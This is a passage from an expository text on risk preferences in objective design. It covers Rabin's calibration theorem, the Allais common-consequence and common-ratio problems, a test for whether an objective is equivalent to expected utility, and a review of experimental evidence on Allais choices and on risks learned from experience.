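$$u(t\cdot h)=\bigl(1-e^{-\alpha r}\bigr)+e^{-\alpha r}\,u(h)$$

This is the recursive form from the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, with a discount of $e^{-\alpha r}$ that varies from step to step. It works as long as no step has a negative reward. Safety designers care most about losses, but a loss would need a discount above 1, which the theorem does not allow.

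### Rabin's calibration theorem

The economist Matthew Rabin raised a different problem in 2000. He showed that if a concave utility function explains caution about small stakes, it implies absurd caution about large ones.

Sarver (2024), in *Puzzles and Paradoxes for Expected Utility*, gives a short proof about a person who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. The proof works outwards from present wealth in blocks of $110. Refusing the bet means that, at any wealth level, the person's last $100 is worth at least as much to them as the next $110. Because their utility function is concave, each $110 block is then worth at least 1.1 times the block above it.

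Call the value of the first block above present wealth $v$. Each further block upwards is worth at most 1/1.1 of the one before, so all possible gains together, however large, are worth no more than

$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{1.1}+\frac{1}{1.1^2}+\cdots\right)=11v$$

Going down, the first block is worth at least $1.1v$, the second at least $1.1^2v$, and so on. Eight blocks, or $880, are worth at least $12.6v$. The person must therefore refuse a 50-50 bet between losing $880 and winning a billion dollars.

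The exponential function behaves like this at every level of wealth. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the value that gave a reasonable answer for the two routes, an agent refuses any gamble with an even chance of losing 700 points, however large the possible gain. A designer who chooses the curve by asking about small losses should therefore check what it implies for large ones.

The cause is that a smooth utility function is nearly straight over short distances. For a bet with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, scaled by a factor $t$, the certainty equivalent is approximately

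$$w+t\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2A(w)$$

where $w$ is present wealth and $A(w)$ measures the curvature there. Halving the bet halves its expected gain but cuts the cost of its risk to a quarter, so an expected-utility maximiser accepts some amount of any favourable bet. To explain why people refuse small ones, the curve has to be extremely sharp. In Sarver's summary, small bets imply a coefficient of relative risk aversion (a standard measure of curvature) of 45 or more, the stock market implies about 18, and large risks to earnings or a business imply 10 or less.

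One can object to the premise that a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. If they refuse it only at their present wealth, their utility function may bend sharply there and be almost straight elsewhere, and nothing absurd follows. The premise is strong, as it was in Samuelson's theorem about repeated bets, but Sarver notes that the paradox still holds if people become more willing to take small bets as they grow very rich.

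Another reply, from Cox and Sadiraj, is that the argument applies to utility of total wealth but not to utility of income, meaning the gains and losses from the bet itself. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, sets out this dispute. The axioms allow either kind of outcome, so expected utility theory can still hold if outcomes are income. Using income is natural for a system whose return starts at zero on each run, but it makes the system's caution depend on where the designer ends one run and begins the next. It also doesn't help the exponential function, which refuses the same bets regardless of the starting total.

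Rabin himself suspected that the cause was loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss from one's present position more heavily than an equal gain. He treated this as a departure from expected utility. But giving up expected utility does not automatically remove the problem. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general theories that drop expected utility, so a designer who adopts one of them still has to check how it behaves at both small and large stakes.

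## Testing an objective against the Allais choices

No utility function fits the Allais choices, however sharply it curves, so they challenge expected utility more directly than Rabin's theorem does. A designer can also use them to check quickly whether a proposed objective amounts to maximising the expectation of some utility function.

### The common consequence problem

Maurice Allais published the first problem in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953), with prizes of 100 and 500 million francs. Later versions usually give the prizes in dollars. A person chooses between lotteries A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

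| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | $1 million |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | $1.39 million |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | $0.11 million |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | $0.50 million |

Many people choose A and D. Choosing A gives up $390,000 on average to avoid a 1% chance of getting nothing. That conflicts with maximising expected reward. A sufficiently curved utility function can explain choosing A, but it can't explain the same person choosing both A and D.

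Write $u(0)$, $u(1)$ and $u(5)$ for the utilities of the three prizes. A person who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

$$u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.89\,u(1)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(1)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1)>0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring D to C requires

$$0.10\,u(5)+0.90\,u(0)>0.11\,u(1)+0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides gives

$$0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0)>0.11\,u(1)$$

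This is the reverse of what choosing A required. The contradiction holds for any $u$, so a larger penalty for getting nothing cannot remove it.

Mongin's *The Allais paradox* connects the problem with the independence axiom by introducing an extra lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. A and B both give an 89% chance of $1 million. In the remaining 11% of cases, A pays $1 million and B gives the extra lottery. C and D are the same as A and B respectively, except that they pay nothing in the 89% of cases. This change is the same for both options, so under independence it should not affect the choice.

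This step assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equal to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin points out that we cannot tell from the choices alone whether people reject that assumption, independence or both. If a designer computes an objective from the final distribution of returns, the objective satisfies the assumption automatically, so this ambiguity does not arise.

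### The common ratio problem

Allais's 1953 article also contains a more complex example of a second effect. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, use a simpler and widely studied version:

- E pays $3,000 for certain.
- F pays $4,000 with probability 0.80, and otherwise nothing.
- G pays $3,000 with probability 0.25, and otherwise nothing.
- H pays $4,000 with probability 0.20, and otherwise nothing.

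The common pattern is to choose E over F and H over G. The zero point of utility is arbitrary, so we can set $u(0)=0$. Choosing E then requires

$$u(3000)>0.80\,u(4000)$$

Choosing H requires

$$0.20\,u(4000)>0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying both sides by 4 gives $0.80\,u(4000)>u(3000)$, which again contradicts the first choice.

G is a 25% chance of playing E, and H is a 25% chance of playing F. The problem therefore has the same structure as the trip that a storm may cancel. An operator who makes the Allais choices could prefer the slow route when the trip is certain to go ahead, but the fast route when the storm will probably cancel the trip.

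### The probability triangle

A diagram shows both contradictions at once. Two probabilities completely describe a lottery with three possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) puts the probability of the worst outcome, $p_1$, on the horizontal axis and that of the best outcome, $p_3$, on the vertical axis, so every lottery is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents getting one outcome for certain, with the middle outcome at the bottom left, the best at the top and the worst at the bottom right.

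An indifference line joins lotteries that a person considers equally good. Under expected utility, the points on such a line satisfy

$$p_1u_1+(1-p_1-p_3)\,u_2+p_3u_3=k$$

for some constant $k$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes. This is a straight line with slope

$$\frac{u_2-u_1}{u_3-u_2}$$

The slope does not depend on $k$, so all the lines are parallel. A steeper slope means more risk aversion, because the person needs a larger increase in the chance of the best outcome to accept a given increase in the chance of the worst.

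In the first Allais problem, A is at (0, 0) and B at (0.01, 0.10), while C is at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The segments from A to B and from C to D both have a slope of 10. A person prefers A to B if the indifference lines near A are steeper than that, and prefers D to C if the lines near D are flatter, so parallel indifference lines cannot produce both preferences. Under expected reward, the indifference lines have a slope of ¼, which leads to B and D. Under exponential utility, their slope passes 10 when $\alpha$ reaches about 2.4 per million dollars, and the choices switch together to A and C. In the common ratio problem, the two segments have a slope of 4, and the same reasoning applies.

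Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, calls the pattern that would fit the Allais choices "fanning out". The indifference lines are steep near the better lotteries, towards the top left, and become flatter towards the bottom right, which means that people become more averse to risk as the lotteries improve. Someone who had an 89% chance of $1 million and missed it may not want to run a further risk of ending with nothing, while someone who expected nothing in those 89% of cases may be readier to gamble if they get a chance to win. Machina stresses that the person's beliefs about the probabilities stay the same and only their willingness to bear the risk changes.

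Fanning out also describes choices between losses, which matter more in safety decisions. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky changed the prizes in the common ratio problem to losses, the usual choices reversed. People tended to risk the larger loss rather than accept the smaller one for certain, but preferred to risk the smaller loss when both were unlikely. With the larger loss as the triangle's worst outcome and no loss as its best, these choices again imply steeper lines near the better lotteries.

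If an operator maximizes expected utility, a designer who measures that utility by asking the operator to compare gambles should get the same utility curve whichever probability the questions use. Machina reports that questions with a higher probability of the best outcome tend to produce a higher curve, as fanning out predicts. The designer should therefore repeat the questions at several probabilities before relying on the resulting function.

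### What Allais meant to show

The problem grew out of a conference on risk that France's national research centre held in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage led the defence of expected utility. Allais led the opposition, with support from two other French economic engineers, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. Mongin found no mention of the problem in the published discussions, although Massé and Morlat presented similar counterexamples. Allais probably first put it to Savage in a conversation outside the sessions. Savage's answers violated expected utility, although he later had second thoughts about them. Allais wrote up the argument that summer and published it in 1953.

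Mongin argues that Allais intended the problem as an argument about how a rational person may behave, although most researchers since the late 1970s have treated it as evidence about how people do behave. Almost everyone at the conference already accepted that expected utility described real people badly. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as a description of behavior but defended it as a standard of rational choice.

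In Mongin's reconstruction, Allais's argument starts from this agreement. Allais then says that the axioms cannot settle what a rational person should do, because one can also ask whether a rational person should accept the axioms. He next offers a minimal definition, under which a rational person ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and prefers any lottery that shifts probability from worse outcomes to better ones. These conditions do not imply expected utility. Since an opponent could reply that the definition is too weak, Allais finally proposes observing how people whom others generally regard as rational actually choose. The Allais problem belongs to this last step, because Allais believed that prudent people who understood probability would choose A and D.

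Allais gave two reasons why they might. One is the value of certainty, which only A offers. His Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), describes this as a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty". He objected that expected utility ignores how the psychological values of the outcomes are spread around their mean. The other is that the parts of a lottery can complement each other. An 11% chance of $1 million may be worth more when it makes $1 million certain than when the other 89% of cases pay nothing.

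Mongin thinks these reasons support only the modest conclusion that a rational person may depart from expected utility. Allais was also tempted by the stronger conclusion that rationality requires this in some situations. Supporting the stronger conclusion would take evidence that people who reflect on their choices, and apply general rules they are willing to defend, settle on rules that allow only the Allais choices.

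### The traffic-signal version

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) applies the argument to reinforcement learning with an example about traffic lights. Each outcome is a throughput, the number of vehicles that reach their destination per unit of time.

| Policy | Chance of 100 | Chance of 1,000 | Chance of 10,000 | Mean throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
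| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1,891 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 199 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1,090 |

The probabilities match those of lotteries A to D, so the algebra is the same. Prashanth and colleagues state that people usually choose Policy 1 over Policy 2 and Policy 4 over Policy 3, and they conclude that expected utility is the wrong objective for a system that should follow human preferences.

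The example shows that if the people a controller serves have both preferences, no function of throughput has an expected value that represents those preferences, so redesigning a throughput reward will not help.

But the paper presents no survey of drivers or traffic engineers showing that they have these preferences. It applies to traffic signals a finding about gambles for money, where one person receives one prize. A traffic signal serves thousands of people every day, and if its good and bad days are independent, the policy with the higher mean is likely to do better over many days. Even if drivers did make the Allais choices, a city would still have to decide whether its signals should follow those preferences.

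Prashanth and colleagues replace expected utility with cumulative prospect theory, a rank-dependent theory that also measures gains and losses from a reference point. In a simulated road network, they trained one controller on average delay, another on expected utility and a third on the prospect-theory score. The third did best on the prospect-theory score, which it was trained to maximise. This shows that the training method worked, but it doesn't show whether drivers would prefer the outcome.

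### How to run the test

The two Allais problems can test any objective that gives a lottery a score:

1. Write the four lotteries of one problem as distributions of the return, each settled by a single draw.
2. Compute the objective's score for all four.
3. Compare the ranking of the first pair with that of the second. If the objective ranks A above B but D above C, or B above A but C above D, it is not equivalent to maximising the expectation of any utility function.
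4. Repeat with the other problem, where the reversals are E with H and F with G.

The table shows the results of the test for four objectives. Prizes are in millions of dollars for A to D and in thousands for E to H. The third objective combines square-root utility with the rule from Thoma's example, which squares the probability of doing better than each outcome. The fourth uses the utility and weighting functions from the traffic simulation and counts every prize as a gain.

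| Lottery | Expected reward | Square-root utility | Square-root utility, squared probabilities | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.39 | 1.11 | 0.992 | 1.49 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.77 |
| E | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.732 | 2.63 |
| F | 3.20 | 1.60 | 1.280 | 2.06 |
| G | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.108 | 0.76 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.88 |

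Under expected reward and square-root utility, the preference never reverses, as the theory requires. The objective with squared probabilities reproduces the Allais choices only in the first problem, and the prospect-theory objective reproduces them only in the second. The prospect-theory objective also ranks Policy 2 above Policy 1 in the traffic example, by about 939 to 437, contrary to the choice that Prashanth and colleagues attribute to people. A designer who adopts an objective because it is supposed to match human choices should check that it does so with the chosen parameters.

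The two rankings can agree even when an objective violates independence, because the prizes may be too far from the point where its choices change. A more sensitive test is to adjust the best prize until A and B score equally, then check whether C and D do too, as they must under expected utility. For the prospect-theory objective, A and B tie when the best prize is about $1.55 million, but C and D tie at about $1.05 million. When the best prize is between those values, this objective also produces the Allais choices in the first problem.

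The size of a reversal also matters. Chambers and Echenique use a version of prospect theory, with different parameters, that predicts the choices E and H. Raising the chance of winning in G from 25% to 27% is enough to remove the conflict. They also prove more generally that preferences that nearly satisfy the axioms lie close to some expected utility function. Two percentage points may be negligible in a choice between cash prizes, but they are twice the fast route's crash probability.

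Designers can run the same check on their own options. Suppose a planner picks the route with the highest mean return among those with a crash probability of at most 0.5%. It rejects the fast route, where the vehicle crashes 1% of the time, and takes the slow one. If there is an even chance that a storm will cancel the trip, for a return of 0, the fast route's overall crash probability falls to 0.5% and the planner switches to it, even though the vehicle would still crash on 1% of the trips that go ahead.

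## How strong the evidence for Allais choices is

Many people make the Allais choices, but the number depends heavily on the prizes, the probabilities and how the experimenter presents them. Economists also disagree about whether the choices reflect a stable preference or partly random error. A designer who gives up expected utility to match human preferences needs to know that people hold those preferences consistently.

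### The original figures and two large reviews

The best-known figures come from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). They gave 95 people the common ratio problem with imaginary prizes in Israeli pounds, and 80% chose the sure 3,000 (E) over the 80% chance of 4,000 (F). In the scaled-down pair, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 (H) over the 25% chance of 3,000 (G). If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have chosen both E and H. Nobody can work out the exact share because the raw data are lost.

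Two reviews have reanalysed the experiments that followed. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) covers the common consequence effect, and *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) covers the common ratio effect. Both reviews count a design as showing the standard effect if significantly more people reverse their choice in Allais's direction than in the opposite one.

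| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental designs | 81 | 143 |
| Pairs of choices | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Designs with the standard effect | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| Designs with no systematic effect | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Designs with the reverse effect | 19.8% | 10.5% |

Blavatskyy and colleagues call the common consequence effect fragile. But the percentages depend on what researchers chose to test, so they are not estimates of how often the effect occurs in everyday decisions. Some researchers picked prizes and probabilities likely to produce the effect, and others looked for conditions in which it disappears.

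### What produces the effect and what removes it

The table below shows some of the review's common-consequence experiments, from Conlisk (1989), List and Haigh (2005), Huck and Müller (2012), and Baillon and colleagues (2016). Prizes are in 2010 US dollars. Choosing A and D is the Allais pattern, and choosing B and C is its reverse.

| Experiment | Best prize | People | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
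|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, probabilities listed | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, lotteries in three steps | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch population | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch population | $28, hypothetical | 501 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch population | $28, real | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
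| Huck and Müller, students | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 70 | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students | $28, real | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| List and Haigh, students | $12, real | 30 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| List and Haigh, professional traders | $12, real | 54 | 70.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Baillon and colleagues, near-even split | $23, real | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Large prizes make the Allais pattern more common. In Huck and Müller's representative sample of the Dutch population, about a third of people chose A and D when the best prize was millions of dollars, compared with less than a fifth when it was $28. Paying the $28 for real made little difference. The low rates in many experiments with real money may therefore be due more to small prizes than to real payment. In Blavatskyy and colleagues' statistical analysis, a tenfold increase in a real prize is associated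 with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share choosing A and D, compared with about 4 points for a hypothetical prize.

Presentation matters at least as much. Conlisk gave one group the usual list of probabilities and another the same lotteries broken into steps. In the first group, 43.6% chose A and D, compared with 10.8% in the second. Across all the experiments, listing the probabilities raises that share by about 13.5 percentage points compared with describing the lotteries in stages or as frequencies, such as 11 cases in 100. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that the staged and frequency formats make the problem easier and so reduce mistakes. Stages also make independence easier to see, because the part the lotteries share is shown separately.

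The Allais effect can reverse when the risky lottery splits the probability it takes from the middle prize more evenly between the best and worst outcomes. Compared with A, Allais's lottery B moves 11 percentage points from the middle prize, 10 to the best prize and only 1 to nothing. In the second pair, a 10% chance of $5 million then looks much like an 11% chance of $1 million, so many people may just compare the prizes. With a roughly even split, the two chances no longer look alike. In one experiment by Baillon and colleagues, with a split of 20 points to 25, more than half of the participants chose B and C, the reverse of the Allais pattern. A middle prize close to the best one makes the Allais pattern more likely.

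Experience with risk may also matter. Of List and Haigh's 54 professional traders, 7 chose A and D and 9 chose B and C, so they showed no systematic effect. Among their 30 students, 13 chose A and D and 3 chose B and C. But the samples were small and the best prize was about $12, so the comparison does not show how traders would treat a loss that could end their careers. In Huck and Müller's experiments, students violated expected utility less often than the general population did, so students are not always more prone to the effect.

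An effect can also be statistically significant when very few people violate expected utility. In Huck and Müller's student experiment with a hypothetical $28 prize, only 4 of 79 students did so, all in Allais's direction.

Repetition also weakens the effect, which is relevant to systems that make the same decision many times. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports seven studies with 2,391 participants. Telling people a gamble would be played many times reduced common ratio effects on average but did not eliminate them, although earlier research had suggested that repetition made them disappear.

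### How random error can look like an Allais preference

People often choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries twice. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that this randomness alone could explain much of the evidence for the common ratio effect.

Suppose everyone maximises expected utility and slightly prefers the sure 3,000 to the gamble. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the advantage of E over F is

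$$d=u(3000)-0.80\,u(4000)$$

G and H offer the same prizes at a quarter of the probabilities, so the advantage of G over H is $d/4$. If each comparison is subject to a random error of the same typical size, the error will overturn the smaller advantage more often than the larger one, so more people will choose E than G even if nobody has an Allais preference.

For example, if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $d$, a person chooses E 84% of the time but G 60% of the time. If the two errors are independent, 34% of people will choose E and H, and 10% will choose F and G. An experimenter who compared those last two figures would report a strong common ratio effect.

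In this example most people still choose G, whereas most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose H. A mixture of people can also produce a majority for H. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, McGranaghan and colleagues (2022) describe a population in which two-thirds prefer E and G and one-third prefer F and H. The larger group always chooses E but picks at random between G and H, while the smaller group always chooses F and H. Two-thirds of the population then choose E, but only one-third choose G.

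The appendix also gives the largest gap this explanation allows. If a person can make more errors in either pair, the share choosing G can be up to 50 percentage points below the share choosing E. Kahneman and Tversky's figures, 80% for E and 35% for G, differ by 45 points, which is within that limit. But if everyone makes at least as many errors in the scaled-down pair as in the original one, as the usual argument assumes, the share choosing G must be at least half the share choosing E. At least 40% would then have to choose G, slightly more than the 35% they found, although with 95 people the difference could easily be chance.

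Paired valuations are meant to avoid this problem. The experimenter asks what sure sum would be exactly as good as F, an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what prize, won with a probability of 25%, would be exactly as good as H, a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser should give the same amount both times. A person who says 2,500 and then 3,200 has a common ratio preference, because they would prefer a sure 3,000 to F but prefer H to a 25% chance of 3,000.

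A choice shows only which side of the point of indifference a person is on, while a valuation estimates the point itself. Errors in the two valuations may differ in size, but if they are equally likely to go in either direction, they should not make one valuation systematically higher. McGranaghan and colleagues used this method with 900 participants online and found no systematic common ratio preference. The same participants then chose between pairs of lotteries, and the researchers used these choices to show how noise can produce the effect in people without the preference.

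Earlier valuation studies had also found small differences. McGranaghan and colleagues identified only six studies that used valuations with common ratio problems. Two of those studies provided usable averages, covering six pairs of valuations. Across those pairs, the second valuation ranged from about 5% below the first to about 12% above it.

Valuations also have problems. Shubatt and Yang argue that people's stated valuations systematically vary less than their true values, which could hide a common ratio preference in the 2024 data. How people are asked can also change the result. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* reports the usual Allais pattern when people choose between lotteries, but not when they price them or rate how happy they would be with them.

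### The majority test

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that the noise argument depends on where the randomness enters. If a person's tastes vary from moment to moment but always follow expected utility, scaling down the probabilities does not change how often the person chooses the safer lottery. Any difference between the shares choosing E and G is then evidence against expected utility. McGranaghan and colleagues instead add a separate error to the value of each lottery, which produces preferences that almost never satisfy independence at any given moment.

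Echenique and Tserenjigmid also show that valuation tests can mislead. Under one set of assumptions that McGranaghan and colleagues use to criticise choice experiments, an expected-utility maximiser's average valuations can take almost any pair of values. Comparing how often one valuation exceeds the other works better, but it can still fail if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

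They recommend a stricter test, which counts a common ratio effect only if a majority chooses E and a majority chooses H. In the normal-error example above, 60% still choose G, so the test correctly finds no violation. The test finds the standard effect in 41% of the 143 designs in the common ratio review and the reverse effect in 7%. In the 2024 data, it finds each effect in 10% of the designs.

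Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower rate in the 2024 data partly to the choice of prizes and probabilities. They calculated what a person who follows a version of prospect theory would choose in 3,645 common ratio problems. Only 383, or 10.5%, produced the Allais pattern. In the rest, one lottery was usually so much better than the other that scaling the probabilities could not reverse the preference. This can explain why the standard effect was uncommon in the 2024 experiments, but not why the reverse effect was equally common.

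The majority test is reliable for one person's repeated choices under a wide range of assumptions about noise, but less reliable for a group whose members have different preferences. Suppose 60% of a group prefer E and G, always choose E, and choose G 77% of the time, while the other 40% always choose F and H. The group then chooses E over F 60% of the time and H over G 54% of the time, although every member's preferences fit expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that group data are useful only to the extent that people share preferences.

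However, a test that allows for every pattern of error will miss real violations. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated noisy choices by a prospect-theory agent, the most permissive criterion rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

### Testing one person at a time

An experiment in Zurich avoids the problem of mixed groups by looking for stable preferences in each individual. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, gave 115 students 18 pairs of lotteries, repeated each pair 11 times, and paid out one randomly selected choice. In the pairs used to test the Allais effects, students chose the same lottery all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

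The researchers also measured how long each choice took. People usually decide faster, and make fewer mistakes, when they have a strong preference. Suppose a person chooses lottery X more often than lottery Y across the 11 repetitions. For every time limit, the researchers compare how often the person chose X and Y within that limit. If X is never behind, and is ahead for at least one limit, then within a broad class of models, every model that fits the data must give X a higher utility than Y. The researchers do not need to know the shape of the utility function or the distribution of the errors. If the condition fails, they draw no conclusion about that pair.

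The method identified a preference in 89% of cases. The table covers people whose preferences were identified in both parts of a problem and gives the share who preferred the riskier lottery.

| Problem | When the safer option is certain | When neither option is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio 1 | 8.5% | 60.6% |
| Common ratio 2 | 11.6% | 65.3% |
| Common ratio 3 | 14.4% | 51.5% |
| Common consequence 1 | 36.9% | 52.4% |
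| Common consequence 2 | 33.3% | 31.1% |
| Common consequence 3 | 34.4% | 52.7% |

This is the strongest evidence that some people have stable common ratio preferences. The evidence for the common consequence effect is weaker, because one of the three problems showed no effect and the other two showed smaller shifts. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that earlier choice data alone did not settle the question. The participants in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' study were students playing for small sums, and the published example of the study's common ratio problems uses the same probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky's.

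People also differ in how they depart from expected utility. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) classified 38% of its participants as following prospect theory and 28% as following expected utility. The other 34% fitted salience theory, in which people focus on the outcomes that differ most between the options. An objective fitted to average choices could therefore misrepresent most of the people it is meant to serve.

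### A wider range of probabilities

Most experiments have used probabilities close to those in the original problems. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested 20 combinations of probabilities with 2,102 participants, relying mainly on valuations. They linked the two Allais problems through sets of three comparisons, such as these:

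- $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $35.
- $27 for certain, or a lottery with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35.
- A 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35.

A person who maximizes expected utility must take the riskier option in all three comparisons or in none. The first and third comparisons form a common ratio problem, and the second and third form a common consequence problem. The riskier option in the second comparison is equivalent to a 90% chance of the sure $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble from the first comparison.

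Near the classic probabilities, McGranaghan and colleagues found both standard effects. Across much of the wider range, people were most willing to take the risk in the mixture, less willing in the scaled-down pair, and least willing in the original pair. This gives a modest common ratio effect but a pronounced reverse common consequence effect. The common ratio effect grew with more severe scaling and disappeared at the two mildest levels. Individuals varied widely, and the most common pattern accounted for only 15% of observations.

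None of the leading alternatives to expected utility that McGranaghan and colleagues examined predicts this combination. They propose a model of "upside potential", in which people weigh the total chance of winning something against how much they value the possible winnings. The mixture appeals to such a person because it adds a chance of $35 while keeping the chance of winning something at 99%. The model was built to explain these results, so it still needs testing on new data. The findings also weaken the case for choosing an objective on the grounds that it reproduces people's choices in the two original Allais problems, since it may predict their choices badly at other probabilities.

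### Risks learned from experience

In all the experiments so far, participants read the probabilities. People often learn about a risk from experience, and they then tend to give rare events less weight. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared the two situations in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. One group read descriptions of the lotteries. The other group could press each of two unlabelled buttons on a screen as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome each time, before making a single choice that counted.

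| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of gaining 4 | Sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of gaining 4 | 25% chance of gaining 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

The first two rows are Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem with smaller prizes. People who read the probabilities showed the usual Allais pattern, and people who sampled showed its reverse. In the third row, sampling doubled the share of people who accepted a 10% chance of the large loss.

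A main cause was that people looked at few outcomes. The median participant sampled 15 in total, or seven or eight from each button. If an option has a 10% chance of a large loss, someone who samples it eight times has a 43% chance of never seeing the loss.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) reviewed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They confirmed that people choose differently when risks are described to them than when they learn the risks from experience, and that small samples are the largest cause of this gap. Some gap remained even when people had seen the outcomes in nearly their true proportions. Its size also depended on the type of problem, including whether one option was certain.

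### What this means for rare disasters

Disasters are usually much rarer than the losses in these experiments, so personal experience is an even poorer guide to them. On the fast route, where the vehicle crashes on 1 trip in 100, an operator who watches 50 trips has a 61% chance of seeing no crash. If the crash probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no crash in 1,000 trips is about 90%. An operator who is comfortable with the fast route after a long safe record may not have considered how much crash risk to tolerate. The designer should state the probability, explain where it comes from, and ask the operator again.

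Stating the probability can bring the Allais pattern back, because a choice about a rare disaster has several of the features that encourage it. Compared with the slow route, the fast route moves 99 percentage points of probability to the best outcome and 1 to the worst. The slow route's return of 70 is also close to the best return of 100 when both are compared with the crash at −2,000. The most similar common consequence experiment, by Kahneman and Tversky, had prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 pounds and moved 33 points to the best outcome and 1 to the worst. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that 59% of its participants made the Allais choices. An operator may therefore switch to the fast route when a storm is likely, as in the earlier example.

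The format can change the answer, so the designer should present the same risk in more than one way. One version can list the overall probabilities, and another can separate the storm from the choice of route. If the operator reverses the choice only when the probabilities are listed together, Conlisk's results suggest that the format may be causing the reversal. A reversal that persists across formats and repeated questions is better evidence of a real preference.

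The experiments involve much smaller stakes than a disaster does. In the common consequence experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed, the largest real prize was about $1,700, and the prizes in the millions were all hypothetical. These experiments also offered only gains, so the worst outcome was winning nothing. A crash or a flood leaves people worse off than before, so a designer who relies on these experiments assumes that people would treat such a loss as they treat a missed prize.

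## Whether people stand by their choices on reflection

A person can make the same choice every time and still regard it as a mistake once someone points out what it implies. If an operator makes the Allais choices but would change one of them after seeing how they conflict, a designer who copies the original choices builds a mistake into the objective. The designer has better reason to treat the choices as a considered preference if the operator understands the conflict and keeps both. Researchers have tried to separate these two cases since the 1960s, but their results depend heavily on how they present the conflict.

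### Savage's tickets

After making the Allais choices, A and D, Savage redrew the problem as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With the dollar prizes, his table looks like this:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

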